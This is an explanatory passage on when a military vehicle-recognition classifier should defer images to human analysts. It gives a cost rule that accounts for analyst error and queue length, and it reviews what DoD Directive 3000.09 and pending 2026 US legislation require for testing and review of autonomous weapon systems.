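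One person reviewing that queue has to rush, fall behind or skip some images. People who see many false alarms also tend to take the next alarm less seriously, an effect known as alarm fatigue. They may then easily overlook a real confuser among hundreds of ordinary T-72s.

The cost rule can include the analyst's mistakes. If the analyst mislabels a share h of deferred images, the system should accept its own label when

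eC < D + hC

If a wrong label carries a loss of 20 and a deferral a loss of 1, the break-even error rate is 5% with an analyst who is never wrong and 7% with one who is wrong 2% of the time. If a long queue pushes the analyst's error rate to 15%, the break-even rate becomes 20%, and D, the loss from deferring, probably rises as well because the target may move while the image waits. The system should then accept labels that it would have deferred when the queue was short, even though the classifier has not improved. If the analyst can see only 60 of the 540 images, the system should send the 60 for which review would prevent the most expected harm. The other labels can stay marked as unreviewed so that nobody assumes an analyst approved them.

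Too few rejections might also leave analysts out of practice at examining difficult images. The US Senate's 2026 draft defence act reflects a broader version of this concern. One section would instruct the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### What US policy requires

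The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on testing weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't normally cover a recogniser that only labels vehicles for intelligence analysts. Four of its requirements bear on changed conditions:

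- Developers must test systems realistically enough to give sufficient confidence that they will work in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.
- If a system can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.
- The military services must provide for monitoring that identifies when a change in the system's design or operating environment calls for more testing.
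- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval.

The senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to certain defensive systems under an operator's supervision, but the testing requirements do.

This comes closest to the policy of rejecting untested conditions, because approval extends only to certain environments and targets. Either a new target class or a new type of terrain can trigger a review. But the review covers a whole weapon system and happens before development and fielding, so it doesn't determine what the software should do with one image of a T-72 in snow.

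The directive also leaves much to judgement. It requires a new review only when the differences are substantial, and officials might not consider a move from open ground to woodland substantial, although it ruined the accuracy of radar networks. The policy and responsibilities sections set no maximum error rate, but they make one official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

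The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the week of the deadline, still treated the update as unfinished. The requirements above come from the 2023 text, which the Pentagon may have updated since then.

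Congress has been considering its own rules. The Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would set legal requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. The House's draft defence act would instead require the Pentagon to update the directive. The Arms Control Association says it is uncertain whether Congress will pass the new draft rules.

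CSIS wants the update to define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. Under that definition, a recogniser built into such software would be part of a weapon system, and using it in a substantially different environment could require a new review even if the drones and missiles stayed the same.
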